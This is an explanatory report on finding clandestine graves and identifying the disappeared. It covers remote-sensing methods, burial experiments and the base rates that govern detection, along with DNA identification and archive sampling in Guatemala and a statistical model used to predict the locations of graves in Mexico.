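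Searchers use thermal cameras to find ground that is warmer or cooler than its surroundings. Decay gives off heat, and loose or damp soil warms and cools at a different rate from packed soil, so a grave can be either warmer or cooler than the ground around it. In a test in Australia, instruments in the soil showed that a grave with one body was warmer than an empty pit of the same size for nearly the whole period. A deeper grave with six bodies was cooler than its matching empty pit from about the ninth month, so an operator looking only for warm patches would then have missed it.

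Ground-penetrating radar works close to the surface, usually from a cart, although *Utilizing Drone-Based Ground-Penetrating Radar for Crime Investigations* describes radar carried by a drone. If an object lies at depth *z* and the antenna is a distance *x* to one side, the echo returns after

*t* = 2√(*z*² + *x*²) / *v*

where *v* is the speed of the pulse in the soil. At a typical speed of 10 centimetres per nanosecond, an object half a metre down returns an echo after 10 nanoseconds from directly above and after 14 from half a metre to the side. As the antenna passes over, the echoes therefore trace an arch on the screen. Tree roots and stones produce arches too, and wet clay absorbs the pulses before they get far.

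*Geophysical monitoring of simulated homicide burials for forensic investigations* followed buried pigs for ten years. A naked pig gave a faint echo for six years and then none, while a wrapped pig gave a clear echo throughout, probably because the wrapping reflects the pulses. The surveys also picked up many small echoes unrelated to either grave, which would have made it hard to recognise a burial without already knowing where it was.

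### Tests with buried animals and donated bodies

Researchers test these methods by burying animal carcasses or donated human bodies at known locations. The best tests also include empty pits of the same size, because a sensor may respond to the digging rather than the body.

In Costa Rica, Kalacska and colleagues used a backhoe to bury eight young cattle in a pit five metres square in a moist tropical forest, and compared it with an empty control. Five months later they measured the light reflected from the ground, up close and from an aircraft. *Recent advances in forensic anthropology*, a review of research on decomposition, reports that the grave had a distinct signature. The signature changed as plants grew back, but it still differed from that of disturbed soil without carcasses. This suggests that a hyperspectral camera can distinguish a grave from other disturbed soil. But the experiment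 had only one grave, so it provides little evidence of how often the method would fail elsewhere.

The University of Tennessee began the first experiment with human mass graves in 2013. Researchers dug four pits by hand, put six bodies in one, three in another and one in a third, and refilled the fourth without a body. They later added a grave with 24 bodies. With only one empty pit, they could compare graves with a refilled hole, but could not measure how often they would mistake one for the other using a given method.

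The Australian test had better controls. In June 2016 Blau and colleagues buried ten donated bodies in a eucalyptus wood near Sydney, in three graves holding one, three and six bodies. Each grave had a matching empty pit. The team flew lidar over the site after 11 and 16 months and gave the data to a specialist who had never visited the site and did not know how many bodies each pit held.

The specialist found four of the six pits in the first survey and five in the second, which is a good detection rate for pits. Those five were the two larger graves, which held bodies, and all three empty pits. The specialist missed the single burial both times and still could not see it after learning roughly where it was, so the test is discouraging for anyone looking for one murdered person in a hand-dug grave.

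It also shows that graves can stay visible for longer than one might expect. After 16 months, leaves had collected on the largest grave, but its outline was still fairly clear and few plants had grown back.

The newest results come from San Marcos, Texas, where researchers buried donated bodies and exhumed them after 18 months (*In the Aftermath of Tragedies, Mass Graves Abound*, October 2025). Electrical resistance measurements and ground-penetrating radar could mark out areas that might contain a mass grave. A thermal camera on a drone detected the mass grave most clearly just before dawn. The team has since separated limbs from bodies and reburied the remains to imitate a secondary grave like those in Bosnia. This is useful because perpetrators who move the dead leave behind a different mixture of soil and remains.

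Most tests of this kind are small. In the earlier studies of search methods that Blau and colleagues list, the largest number of animals in separate graves was twelve, all of them pigs in an open field. Even a perfect score on a few empty pits would prove little. If a sensor raises a false alarm at a fraction *f* of harmless places, the chance that it raises none at *n* of them is

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

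With three pits and no false alarms, *f* could still be as high as 63%, because a sensor that bad would pass the test 5% of the time. To show by the same standard that *f* is below 1%, a team would need to test 299 harmless places without a false alarm. Animal burrows, drains, fallen trees and old rubbish holes would be just as useful for this as empty pits, since a search team will come across many more of them.

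### Ten graves in a million cells

Small error rates matter because nearly all the ground in a search area is harmless. Suppose investigators search 100 square kilometres, divided into cells of 10 by 10 metres. That makes a million cells. Ten of them contain graves. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the graves, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly ignores 99% of the other cells. It then produces

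10 × 0.90 = 9 true hits

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false ones

Fewer than one flag in a thousand marks a grave. A team checking ten flagged places a day would need about 1,000 working days and would still miss one grave. To produce as many true flags as false ones, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.999%, which no experiment with a handful of pits could demonstrate.

ICMP uses the same rule for DNA matches. A flag is 90 times more likely at a grave than elsewhere (0.90/0.01), so it multiplies the odds of a grave by 90, from about 1:100,000 to about 1:1,100. A patch of odd-coloured soil is much weaker evidence than a DNA match.

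Investigators can do better by shrinking the area or by adding a second, different sensor:

| Search | Cells | Graves | True hits | False hits | Places to check per grave found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 km², one sensor | 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | about 1,100 |
| A map rules out 90% of the land but none of the graves | 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | about 110 |
| All 100 km², two independent sensors that must agree | 1,000,000 | 10 | 8 | 100 | about 13 |
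| Ten hectares chosen from testimony, with one grave | 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 | 10 | about 12 |

The last row resembles La Perla, where testimony and an old photograph narrowed the search to about ten hectares. In this example, testimony that narrows the search that far helps slightly more than a second sensor that covers the whole area.

The row with two sensors is also too optimistic because it assumes that their errors are unrelated. A filled-in ditch may have both a dip in the surface and unusual vegetation, so lidar and a multispectral camera could both flag it as a possible grave. Radar would help more if it responded to something the other two do not measure.

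Mapping can narrow the search for graves at little cost. In Citizen Evidence Lab's *The hunt for mass graves*, Perla Santillán used free software and open data to measure how far known mass graves in Guatemala lie from roads, rivers and villages. The method ruled out more than 90% of the land. But it relies only on graves already found, which may lie closer to roads because graves there are easier to find. A team that searches only the remaining land will miss any graves in the area ruled out.

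The calculation's simplifications partly cancel out. False hits tend to cluster, since one quarry may fill fifty cells, and an analyst can dismiss them all at a glance. But graves are often smaller than a cell, and sensitivity may then be well below 90%.

It also helps explain why the images worked at Srebrenica. An analyst comparing images from 5 July and 27 July could ignore every ditch, quarry and field boundary that appeared in both. The perpetrators had dug large pits with machines, and in most cases survivors or other witnesses had already narrowed the search area. Few of these advantages exist when a family is looking for one person who disappeared several years ago and nobody photographed the ground that month.

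### Why looted sites are easier

Machine learning has done well at a task that looks very similar. In *Satellite-Based Detection of Looted Archaeological Sites Using Machine Learning*, Tadesse, Bartette and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to recognise looting in satellite images of Afghanistan. Their dataset had 1,943 labelled sites, 898 looted and 1,045 intact. The best network reached an F1 score of 0.926.

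The F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged sites that are really looted, with recall, the share of looted sites that the network flags (the same thing as sensitivity):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One network with almost the same score had a precision of 0.904 and a recall of 0.943. The two classes were nearly equal in size, so it wrongly flagged about 9% of the intact sites. A detector with those error rates, applied to the million cells above, would find nine of the ten graves and raise about 86,000 false alarms. Its F1 score would fall to about 0.0002. Tadesse and colleagues never proposed such a use, but an F1 score from a balanced test is a poor guide to how a detector would perform in a search of open land.

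Their network assessed the condition of sites that archaeologists had already located, whereas a team looking for graves does not have a list of sites to assess. People also outlined each site by hand so that the network could ignore nearby roads and fields. Without the outlines, the F1 scores fell by between 0.30 and 0.46.

The small size of graves is another obstacle. Each pixel in the Afghan images covers a square 4.7 metres wide, or about 22 square metres. The single grave in the Australian test measured 2 metres by 30 centimetres, less than 3% of a pixel. Even the grave with six bodies would have filled less than half a pixel. Looters, by contrast, often dig many holes across a site, which changes the texture of the ground over many pixels.

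Collecting 1,943 labelled graves would be very hard. Archaeologists could label the Afghan sites from detailed satellite images because looting is visible from above, but someone has to dig to label a grave with certainty. Digging changes the surface, so only images taken beforehand are useful, and for older graves there may be none. Graves also differ so much that training a network on machine-dug pits in a Bosnian valley might do little to help it find shallow graves in a Mexican desert.

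Santillán notes that organizations are reluctant to share full databases of mass graves, for instance because prosecutions are under way, and that most organizations cannot afford hyperspectral images.

People who develop landmine detectors can make their own examples. *A UAV-Based VNIR Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset for Landmine and UXO Detection* (2025) describes a test field in Oklahoma where researchers planted about 143 inert mines, shells and other explosive devices in 2023. They let the vegetation grow for a year and then photographed the field from a drone. Researchers who study graves cannot obtain that many human bodies for a test, and pigs or cattle are an imperfect substitute.

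Harmless places need labels too, and these may be the easiest to collect, because search teams check many suspicious patches that turn out not to be graves. In Mexico, families have taught themselves to recognise signs of a grave in the terrain, and university scientists now work alongside them, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Ciencia y ‘saberes nacidos desde el dolor’ ayudan a localizar fosas clandestinas*. *Bosques mexiquenses serán rastreados con tecnología para localizar personas desaparecidas* (Vazquez, 2026) reports that the State of Mexico's forestry agency and its search commission have agreed to use drones, satellite images and terrain models to plan forest searches. If such teams recorded the position, date and appearance of every patch they dug, including the empty ones, developers could at least measure how often a detector points to the wrong place.

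## Guatemala: a police archive, army bases and families' DNA

Guatemala's army fought left-wing guerrillas from 1960 to 1996, and most of the victims were Mayan civilians. A UN-backed truth commission, the Commission for Historical Clarification, reported on the war in 1999. According to Peace Accords Matrix, it documented 42,275 victims, including 23,671 of arbitrary execution and 6,159 of enforced disappearance. The commission's conclusions in *Guatemala* attribute 93% of the recorded violations to the state.

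The commission estimated that the real toll was much higher, with more than 200,000 people killed or disappeared (Impunity Watch 2020). About 45,000 of them disappeared, so the commission had recorded only about one in seven disappearances.

### Villages and cities

The commission counted more than 600 massacres, most of them in the countryside. When soldiers killed the people of a village, survivors often knew where the bodies lay and could list the dead. In the cities, police or soldiers usually took one person at a time, and only the captors knew what happened next. Soldiers also took villagers to army bases, and the villagers' families knew as little as families in the capital.

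This difference affects who gets found. The Forensic Anthropology Foundation of Guatemala (FAFG), an independent team that Clyde Snow helped start, has worked on these cases since 1992. By its own count, FAFG has carried out 2,006 investigations and identified 3,994 people. Only 613 were victims of enforced disappearance, about 1.4% of the estimated 45,000 people who disappeared this way. Most of the others identified were presumably massacre victims, whose relatives could tell the team where to dig.

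Families ask for an exhumation through the public prosecutor's office. "We can only dig where the prosecutor allows us to," FAFG's director, Fredy Peccerelli, says in USC Shoah Foundation's *Testimony through the Graves of Guatemala*. Each exhumation is part of a criminal investigation, so the bones can serve as evidence in court. But a prosecutor who does nothing can keep a grave closed even when everyone in the village knows where it is.

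The state left most of this work to private organizations. According to Bournemouth University, the national forensic institute long avoided cases from the war and could not have handled them at the scale needed. Congress never passed a draft law on missing persons.

### Thousands of skeletons without a name

FAFG has its own genetics laboratory, which compares DNA from the dead and from living relatives in one database, as ICMP does in Bosnia, according to FAFG's *Searching for the Disappeared*. FAFG had been digging for about sixteen years when it took its first family reference sample in 2008, from the relatives of Marco Antonio Molina Theissen, a boy who had disappeared. Its laboratory gained accreditation the next year. In November 2009, FAFG launched a campaign called "My Name Is Not XX", after the letters that mark the graves of the unidentified. Global Issues' *RIGHTS-GUATEMALA* (2010)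 describes the campaign's advertisements on city buses, which gave relatives a number to call to give DNA.

ICMP credits FAFG with recovering the remains of more than 7,000 victims from about 1,650 gravesites. Subtracting the 3,994 identifications leaves at least 3,000 people unidentified, and probably more, since ICMP's figure appears to be the older of the two.

The problem is worst at the army bases. At a former base near Comalapa, west of the capital, FAFG began digging in 2002 and found 223 bodies in 53 graves, according to USC Shoah Foundation's *Speaking from the grave*. In 2018, 172 of them were still unidentified, so about 23% had been identified after some sixteen years. National Geographic (2019) describes how a truck took the unidentified skeletons back to the site, where workers sealed each one in a concrete niche labelled with its case number. The rate was similar for remains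 from Sepur Zarco and other former bases in the east. Sebastian reported that FAFG had identified 21 of 110 when the local Maya community buried them.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a laboratory gets usable DNA from 80% of the skeletons, and that enough relatives have given samples for 30% of the victims. If the two are unrelated, the laboratory can identify

0.80 × 0.30 = 24%

Better DNA extraction that raised the 80% to 95% would increase the result to 28.5%, while finding twice as many of the right families would increase it to 48%. Real programs may have different proportions, but relatives of people who died at a base are likely to be particularly hard to find, because prisoners could have come from anywhere in the region. At a massacre site, FAFG knows which village to visit for samples.

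Sometimes no suitable relative is alive to give a reference sample. Soldiers killed whole families, so the parents whose DNA would best identify a child may be in the same grave. DNA could show that a woman and two children in a grave were mother, son and daughter, but it could not identify them unless a more distant relative gave a sample.

A DNA sample from one willing relative may not be enough to identify remains. María Brito, a widow, hoped that bones from the Nebaj area, in the north-west, were her husband's. FAFG's investigator took samples from her and her daughter Teresa. In Bosnia, combining samples from a wife and child gave strong matches.

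Some bones also hold too little DNA to test, which is a physical loss. Before 2008 much of the delay was technical, because FAFG had no genetics laboratory or bank of relatives' DNA of its own. The shortage of family samples since then is harder to classify. The state left collection to a foundation when it could have run a national campaign, which suggests a political cause, but some relatives had died or fled long before anyone could have asked them for a sample.

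### Creompaz

The largest group of bodies comes from a base outside Cobán, in the northern highlands. During the war the army called it Military Zone 21 and used it to hold and kill prisoners. It later became a training centre for UN peacekeepers, known as Creompaz. NISGUA's *CREOMPAZ* (2019) reports that FAFG recovered 558 human remains from fourteen graves there between 2012 and 2015.

Witnesses had said that soldiers brought captives to the base. In one account, a helicopter carried women and children there from Río Negro, a village in the way of a dam. FAFG later found a grave with 17 women, 43 children, one man and two people whose sex it could not determine. DNA identified one of the women as a captive from Río Negro, which confirmed the account. According to Rights Action, a group that funds and campaigns for community organizations, she was one of the first seven people FAFG identified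 from the 535 it had recovered at the base by July 2013.

Identifying one person this way can help identify the others in the grave. If one woman came from Río Negro, investigators have good reason to collect blood samples from survivors of that village and ask them about the other dead. But investigators can't assume that all 63 came from there, because the dead may have come from several places.

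The remains also led to arrests. On 6 January 2016, police detained fourteen former officers. In June, a judge ruled that eight former members of the military should stand trial but released others for lack of evidence, Amnesty International reported at the time. One of the accused, Manuel Benedicto Lucas García, was army chief of staff in 1981 and 1982. More than ten years after the arrests, he has been neither convicted nor acquitted in the case.

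### The Diario Militar

Somigliana considers the detention centres' own lists of prisoners the hardest records to obtain in Argentina. Guatemalan families have part of such a list, the Diario Militar, or "military diary", a security forces logbook smuggled out of the army's files. The National Security Archive, an American research group, made it public in 1999.

The logbook lists 183 people whom the security forces seized between 1983 and 1985, many with a small photograph. It records dates of capture and, often in code, what happened next, with "300" meaning that the captors had killed the prisoner.

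In 2011 FAFG identified two of the men on the list, Amancio Samuel Villatoro and Sergio Saúl Linares Morales, among the skeletons from Comalapa, and it later identified several others there. Such a list shows which families to ask for blood samples, and its dates of death suggest who may share a grave, but it cannot show which skeleton belongs to whom. Without the list, nobody would have had much reason to connect a trade unionist from the capital with a grave in the woods at Comalapa, then some hours away by road.

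The 183 people are about 0.4% of the estimated number of disappeared people. Nobody outside the army knows how many similar books it kept or how many survive. The results from this book are the best evidence that opening the army's files would help identify people.

### Eighty million sheets of paper

After an explosion at a munitions dump, neighbours of a police compound in Guatemala City worried about what was stored there. In July 2005, inspectors from the human rights ombudsman's office searched the compound for explosives and by chance found the records of the National Police, which the government had disbanded after the war. Rats, bats and cockroaches lived among the papers, and rain had soaked many of them.

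Archivists estimated that the archive held about 80 million sheets of paper, which would have filled eight kilometres of shelving. Reading them all would have taken decades, and nobody knew how long the ombudsman would keep control of the building. The archive's managers therefore asked the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a team of statisticians then based at the American non-profit Benetech, how to learn what was in it.

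HRDAG's director, Patrick Ball, recommended a random sample. If researchers choose the files that look most interesting, opponents can accuse them of picking the ones that make the police look bad. That accusation is much harder to make when the files are chosen at random.

A random sample normally starts from a list of everything that could be chosen, and no such list existed. Guzmán, Guberek and colleagues (2013), in *Studying Millions of Rescued Documents*, explain how they used the building itself instead:

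1. The computer first chose rooms. It gave each room a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 in proportion to the length of paper inside, so a room with 5% of the paper got 5% of the line. It then drew 33 random numbers. Some rooms came up more than once, which left 22 or 23 different ones.
2. It shared out 300 sampling points among these rooms, again in proportion to their paper, and used them to choose containers. A container could be a bookcase, a filing cabinet, a sack or a patch of floor.
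3. The field team measured the height, width and depth of the paper in each container and multiplied each by a random number. This gave a point in space. The team took the bundle, box or folder at that point, or drew again if the point fell in empty air.
4. A last random number gave a height within the bundle. The team took the item there and the next two, where an item could be one page or a whole stapled case file.

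Each round produced 300 × 3, or 900, items and took two to three weeks. Over two years the team selected 20,000 documents.

The main difficulty was that archivists were cleaning and moving the papers while the statisticians were sampling them. About 80% of the chosen containers caused no trouble, because they had stayed in place or their contents had moved to one other container. In the rest, papers had been split up, mixed or lost track of. In February 2007 a sinkhole swallowed a street block less than a mile away, and the staff began to pack everything into boxes in case they had to leave. From the tenth round the statisticians stopped choosing containers in advance. Instead, they picked random points throughout the whole volume of the buildings and took whatever paper the points hit. If paper filled 5% of the space, for example, they would need about 6,000 points to hit it 300 times.

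### What a sample can and cannot find

Some documents were more likely than others to be chosen for the sample, so the team gave each sampled document a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. A document with a 1 in 2,000 chance, for example, counts as 2,000 documents. Adding up the weights gives an estimate of the number of documents in the whole archive, which Benetech (2010) put at 31.7 million.

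For a simple random sample of *n* documents, of which a share *p* mention a detention, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of 20,000 sampled documents mention one. The margin of error would be 0.14 percentage points, and the archive would hold about 317,000 such documents, give or take 44,000. The size of the archive hardly affects the margin, so a small sample can describe a very large archive. The real margin would be wider, because neighbouring papers in a bundle tend to resemble each other and so provide less information than papers from different rooms. If the sample provided only as much information as 5,000 independent documents, the margin would double.

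The same sample is of little use for finding one person, which requires someone to search the documents for that person's name. Suppose that 50 of the 31.7 million documents mention Andrés, the invented student from the beginning of the report. The chance that a sample of 20,000 contains even one of them is about 3%.

### The García trial

Both kinds of reading contributed to the first conviction obtained with evidence from the archive. Edgar Fernando García, a 26-year-old student and union leader, disappeared in 1984 after police detained him on his way to work. Researchers at the archive found 667 documents connected with the case. One proposed a reward for four policemen who had carried out an operation against two "subversives" at the place and time of his capture. Others were requests from his relatives to know where he was, which the police never answered.

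Daniel Guzmán, the statistician who worked on the sampling, testified in October 2010. In *Speaking Stats to Justice*, published in *Chance*, he describes comparing the prosecution's 667 documents with the random sample. The two sets were very similar in features such as legibility and whether a document named an author or recipient, which helped to show that the prosecution's documents were typical products of the police bureaucracy.

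Senior coordinating offices had been informed of about 30% of the documents in the sample, but of 70% of those on García. The prosecutors used this difference to argue that the operation was not a private act by a few policemen. Guzmán acknowledges that the 667 documents on García were chosen for their content, so some difference was to be expected. The comparison was therefore weaker evidence than the documents that described the operation.

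The court sentenced two former policemen, Héctor Roderico Ramírez Ríos and Abraham Lancerio Gómez, to 40 years each and told prosecutors to investigate the men's superiors. The papers showed who had captured García, but not where his body was.

Prosecutors still use such records. In June 2026 a court heard evidence from police files and declassified American files in the trial of Juan Francisco Cifuentes Cano, a former police commander. He is accused over the disappearance of Luz Leticia Hernández Agustín in November 1982.

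### What document-reading models could add

The archive's staff have scanned many of the papers, and the University of Texas put a copy of the scans online. The archive once reported scanning 2.8 million pages a year. At that rate, 80 million sheets would take nearly 29 years. To find the papers on a case, users need to know which police unit would have handled it, so the University of Texas at Austin's *About this Site* refers serious users to a 537-page volume on how the police were organized.

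Current AI models can read typed and handwritten pages, find names and dates, and flag misspelled names that may belong to the same person. They could allow searches by name across units, which would help most with people nobody has looked for yet. Chile is already trying machine reading on its archives. It is unclear whether anyone has tried it on the Guatemalan scans.

Developers could test such a model on the 20,000 documents sampled from Guatemala's police archive, comparing its answers with details that human readers have already recorded, such as the sender, the recipient, the date and whether the text mentions acts of violence. Because the documents were chosen at random, the weighted error rates would apply to the whole archive as it stood at the time of sampling. This is an unusual advantage, since most developers have to test on whatever legible pages are available.

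Names would need a separate test, since a model can read dates well and still miss names. Suppose it finds a name on 70% of the pages where the name appears. It would then have a 30% chance of missing a man mentioned on one page, but only about a 0.2% chance of missing a man mentioned on five (0.3<sup>5</sup>), if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a whole bundle can be faded or water-stained. A search for "Fernando García" would also return many different men, and a person would have to check the dates and places to tell them apart.

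The contents of the archive set a firmer limit. Guberek and Hedstrom (2017) studied what it conceals about deaths between 1978 and 1985, and argue that routine police paperwork helped to conceal it. Guzmán's sample also showed that the vast majority of the documents circulated in cities. In the countryside the army was in charge, and FAFG found the bodies at Comalapa and Creompaz on army land. Even if a model read every police file perfectly, the files might show who took Andrés off the bus but not where the army buried him.

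### Who controls the files and the graves

In August 2018 the government and the UN Development Programme, which managed the police archive's money, removed its long-time director, Gustavo Meoño. *Guatemala* (2025), an article on the twentieth anniversary of the archive's discovery, calls it "all but abandoned" and reports that President Bernardo Arévalo's government had been slow to reverse cuts to its budget. Meanwhile, the archive's wet documents continue to decay.

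Other records are in danger too. Confirmado's *Guatemala y la ONU buscan salvar del deterioro el archivo de víctimas* (2026) reports that the government and the UN are trying to save more than 57,000 files on wartime executions, disappearances and other abuses from deterioration.

The obstacle to using the army's archives is more clearly political. Relatives have asked for years to see them and to search every base. In July 2026, after the UN Working Group on Enforced or Involuntary Disappearances visited Guatemala, one of its experts, Ana Lorena Delgadillo, called these the most "urgent and necessary actions" for finding people, according to Justice Info's *UN group probing civil war disappeared asks Guatemala to open military sites*.

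Consuelo Porras was attorney general from 2018 to 2026. During her term the special office for victims of the war was dismantled, and staff who had worked on the cases for years were dismissed or transferred, according to PBI Guatemala's *Monthly Information Package Guatemala* (2026), a bulletin from a group that accompanies threatened activists. More than 40 countries have sanctioned Porras over alleged corruption and crimes against democracy.

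Exhumations did not stop altogether while Porras was in office, although FAFG needs a prosecutor's permission to dig. In December 2025, work began at the former El Cabro army post in Petén, in the north. By April it had uncovered the remains of seven minors and four women, according to Rights Action's *Exhumation of mass grave at El Cabro military base* (2026). The loss of experienced staff probably harmed the trials more than the exhumations, because trials need someone who knows thousands of pages of evidence. Delgadillo has asked the new attorney general, Gabriel García Luna, to investigate accusations that Porras was involved in illegal adoptions of indigenous children in the 1980s. Porras denies the accusations.

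**The courts.** The 1996 amnesty law excludes genocide, torture and enforced disappearance. In 2019 Congress took up a bill to remove these exclusions, but the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Guatemala to shelve it, and it did not become law. Delay can have much the same effect as an amnesty when the defendants are old. Lucas García was on trial for genocide against the Maya Ixil people, and prosecutors had asked for 2,860 years in prison. Just before the verdict, a court ordered the trial to start again. On 15 July 2026 another court moved him from pretrial detention to house arrest. It reasoned that the law allows house arrest even for such charges and that pretrial detention should not become a punishment. PBI Guatemala reports that prosecutors and survivors have appealed, citing the risk that he will flee or obstruct the investigation.

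In the Diario Militar case, the relatives' association FAMDEGUA asked for Judge Abelina Cruz Toscano to be removed, accusing her of hostility towards it. In June a court ruled that the claim rested on suspicion and kept her on the case. That ruling alone does not show political pressure, but the wider pattern is more worrying. In *Visit to Guatemala*, Satterthwaite (2026), the UN expert on the independence of judges, found that political, economic and criminal interests increasingly undermine judicial appointments. Prosecutors have also seen a colleague who investigated corruption, Stuardo Campo, held in pretrial detention since December 2023. In July an appeals court overturned his one acquittal.

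Trials can help the search for victims as well as serve justice. A court can order the army to hand over documents or let a search team onto a base. A defendant may also reveal where the bodies are, although, as in Argentina, a former soldier who doesn't expect a verdict has little reason to do so.

**The new search plan.** In June 2026 Arévalo's government announced the state's first mechanism to look for the disappeared, to run until 2036. Congress had declared the search a national urgency in 2004, and the Inter-American Court has ordered Guatemala to look for victims in fourteen separate judgments. An official of the president's human rights commission told reporters that earlier governments had ignored some 54,000 files on disappeared people. Under the new plan, the state is meant to bring such information together and pay the private organizations that do the searching.

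A single register could save a great deal of work by showing FAFG which families have never given blood and letting investigators compare a police file with a relative's statement. But *Mecanismo de Búsqueda Humanitaria de Personas Desaparecidas* (2026), the government's own description, says the mechanism cannot prosecute or identify remains, so it has to ask other institutions to do both. It depends on executive decisions, and the UN experts warned that it will work only with a legal basis, enough money and protection from changes of government, as Impunity Watch (2026) reports.

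State funding would matter more now because foreign support for FAFG has become less certain since the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. Foreign governments have supported FAFG since the 1990s, when the Dutch embassy funded one of its early projects. In 2022 Guatemala's Congress approved money for thousands of former members of the army's civil patrols, some of whom are accused of war crimes. That makes it harder to argue that the country was too poor to pay for a search.

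## Mexico: predicting where hidden graves lie

Disappearances continue in Mexico, and the perpetrators may be criminal groups, officials, or both working together. *Where are they?*, a 2025 review in *Forensic Science International* by Ruiz Reyes, Congram and colleagues, uses the term "hybrid states" for countries where this happens. In Guatemala, the army did much of the killing, so investigators can at least ask for its archives. In Mexico, many of the people who know where the graves are have never worked for the state, so researchers have tried to predict the locations from data, probably more often than in any other country.

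Mexico had over 135,000 missing people in June 2026, according to Forbes México's *En México, el Mundial reaviva el dolor de seres queridos desaparecidos* (2026), which dates the steep rise to 2006, when President Felipe Calderón launched a war on the drug cartels. On 2 October the country listed 132,844 people as missing, according to ADN Sureste's *México registra 132 mil 844 personas desaparecidas* (2026). By 7 November the consultancy TResearch put the number at 130,835, according to Quadratín Guerrero's *Acumula Sheinbaum 130 mil 835 personas desaparecidas; supera a AMLO* (2026).

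The recent fall does not mean that fewer people are disappearing. The government says it has located 16,003 people reported missing (Jiménez, 2026, *Mexico's Secretary of Governance Announces Group of Experts Will Analyze National Registry*). It attributes 6,939 of these cases to an identity database and only 1,214 to field searches. A new panel of statisticians, AI specialists and experts on disappearance will check the registry, including records with too little information to identify anyone, so the total may change again without anybody being found.

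Counts of graves are even less certain. Universidad Iberoamericana's human rights program puts the total since 2006 at more than 5,000 (Aristegui Noticias, *México registra más de 5 mil fosas clandestinas desde 2006*, 2026). Of these, 524 date from Calderón's term, which ended in 2012 (unomásuno, *Más de 5 mil fosas clandestinas, en los últimos tres sexenios*, 2026). State prosecutors reported 651 graves for 2025 (Hora Cero, *Fiscalías reportaron 651 fosas clandestinas en México en 2025*, 2026), while federal prosecutors reported a twentieth as many (Aristegui Noticias, *FGR reportó 20 veces menos fosas clandestinas que fiscalías estatales en 2025*, 2026).

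### The municipal model

In 2017 HRDAG, whose statisticians had sampled Guatemala's police archive, published a model with the university and Data Cívica, a non-profit in Mexico City. The model scores each of Mexico's roughly 2,500 municipalities on how likely it is to contain clandestine graves that nobody has reported.

*New results for the identification of municipalities with clandestine graves in Mexico* (Meltis, Ruiz and Ball, 2017) explains how the team labelled municipalities. A municipality got a 1 if the press had reported a grave there. The team chose 100 municipalities where, from what it knew of them, it thought the chance of a grave was close to zero, and gave each a 0. The rest got −1, meaning unknown, and the model scores these.

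The team then added about 40 variables describing each municipality's geography, population and level of violence. Boing Boing mentions miles of paved highway and the proportion of teenagers in school. The algorithm that links the variables to the labels is a random forest, which works as follows:

1. The computer draws a random sample of the municipalities labelled 1 or 0.
2. It picks a few variables at random and looks for the cut, such as "more than 100 km of paved highway", that best separates the municipalities with graves from those without.
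3. It splits each of the two resulting groups in the same way, and continues until the groups are nearly pure. The series of cuts is called a decision tree.
4. It grows hundreds of trees, each from a different random sample, and runs every unlabelled municipality through all of them. The score is the average of the trees' results, which in the simplest version is the share of trees that put the municipality among those with graves.

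A common way to choose the best cut is to calculate 2*p*(1 − *p*) for each group, where *p* is the share of its municipalities that have graves. The result is 0 if all or none of them have graves and 0.5 if half do. Suppose a group has ten municipalities, five of them with graves, so its result is 0.5. If the highway cut puts four of the five with graves and one without into the same group, the result for both new groups is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. The computer compares this with the other possible cuts and keeps the one with the lowest result. A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in its sample, and averaging over many trees cancels most of them out.

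For 2015, Apatzingán in Michoacán had the highest score, 93%. The score depends partly on the proportion of 1s and 0s in the team's training data, which may differ from the proportion among the unlabelled municipalities, so it should not be read as a 93% chance of finding a grave.

### A score with no false positives

HRDAG's *Locating Hidden Graves in Mexico*, published in March 2017, reported that the model predicted, with no false positives or false negatives, where people would find graves. The statisticians trained it on data from 2013 and tested it on data from 2014, according to HRDAG's *Machine learning is being used to uncover the mass graves*.

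Testing on a later year is good practice because the model cannot have been trained on that year's results. But roads, schools and murder rates change little in a year. If graves also keep turning up in the same places, a rule that repeats last year's list of places would do well too. The model is useful only to the extent that it predicts better than that rule.

For the revised results, published that November, Meltis and colleagues trained the model on a random half of the labelled municipalities and tested it on the other half, repeating this a thousand times each for 2015 and 2016. For 2015 they again found no false positives, but the model recognised municipalities with graves only "more than half the time", so it may have missed nearly half of them.

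In these tests, a false positive could only come from the 100 municipalities that the team had chosen because they seemed unlikely to have graves. Telling Apatzingán apart from such places is not very hard. By the formula used above for test burials, a model that raises no false alarms at 100 places could still have a false alarm rate of 3%. Running the test a thousand times on the same 100 places does not reduce that uncertainty or provide any information about the large majority of municipalities, which had no label.

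For those municipalities, a high score never counts as an error. HRDAG's project web page, *Mexico*, says that if someone later finds a grave in a high-scoring municipality, the discovery confirms that the model works, and if nobody does, a more intensive search might find one. That is reasonable advice for searchers, but it means that only a thorough search of a whole municipality could prove a high score wrong.

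State prosecutors' records, which the team obtained after making its first predictions from press reports, provided a better test. Prosecutors had recorded graves in several municipalities that the model had scored highly, including Lázaro Cárdenas in Michoacán, San Fernando in Tamaulipas and Nogales in Sonora. Meltis and colleagues took this as proof that the model works, but they did not report how many high-scoring municipalities had no recorded grave. San Fernando was also already notorious, because investigators had dug up nearly 200 bodies there in 2011.

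Meltis and colleagues call their list of likely municipalities for 2015 unsurprising, given how violent those places are. For 2016, the model that included official records gave high probabilities to two less obvious places: 92% to Españita, in the small central state of Tlaxcala, and 91% to Atolinga, in Zacatecas. Finding graves there would be more convincing, because it would show that the model can identify likely sites beyond places Mexicans already know to be violent, such as Michoacán.

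### Municipalities that nobody has searched

The model is trained on graves that people have found and reported. A municipality that nobody has searched therefore has the same record as one with no graves.

Suppose, for example, that there are 200 violent municipalities. Half are on main roads and have local newspapers and families who search. The other half are remote, and armed groups there threaten anyone who asks questions. There are graves in 40 of the municipalities on main roads and 60 of the remote ones. People find and report graves in 30 of those 40, but in only 6 of those 60.

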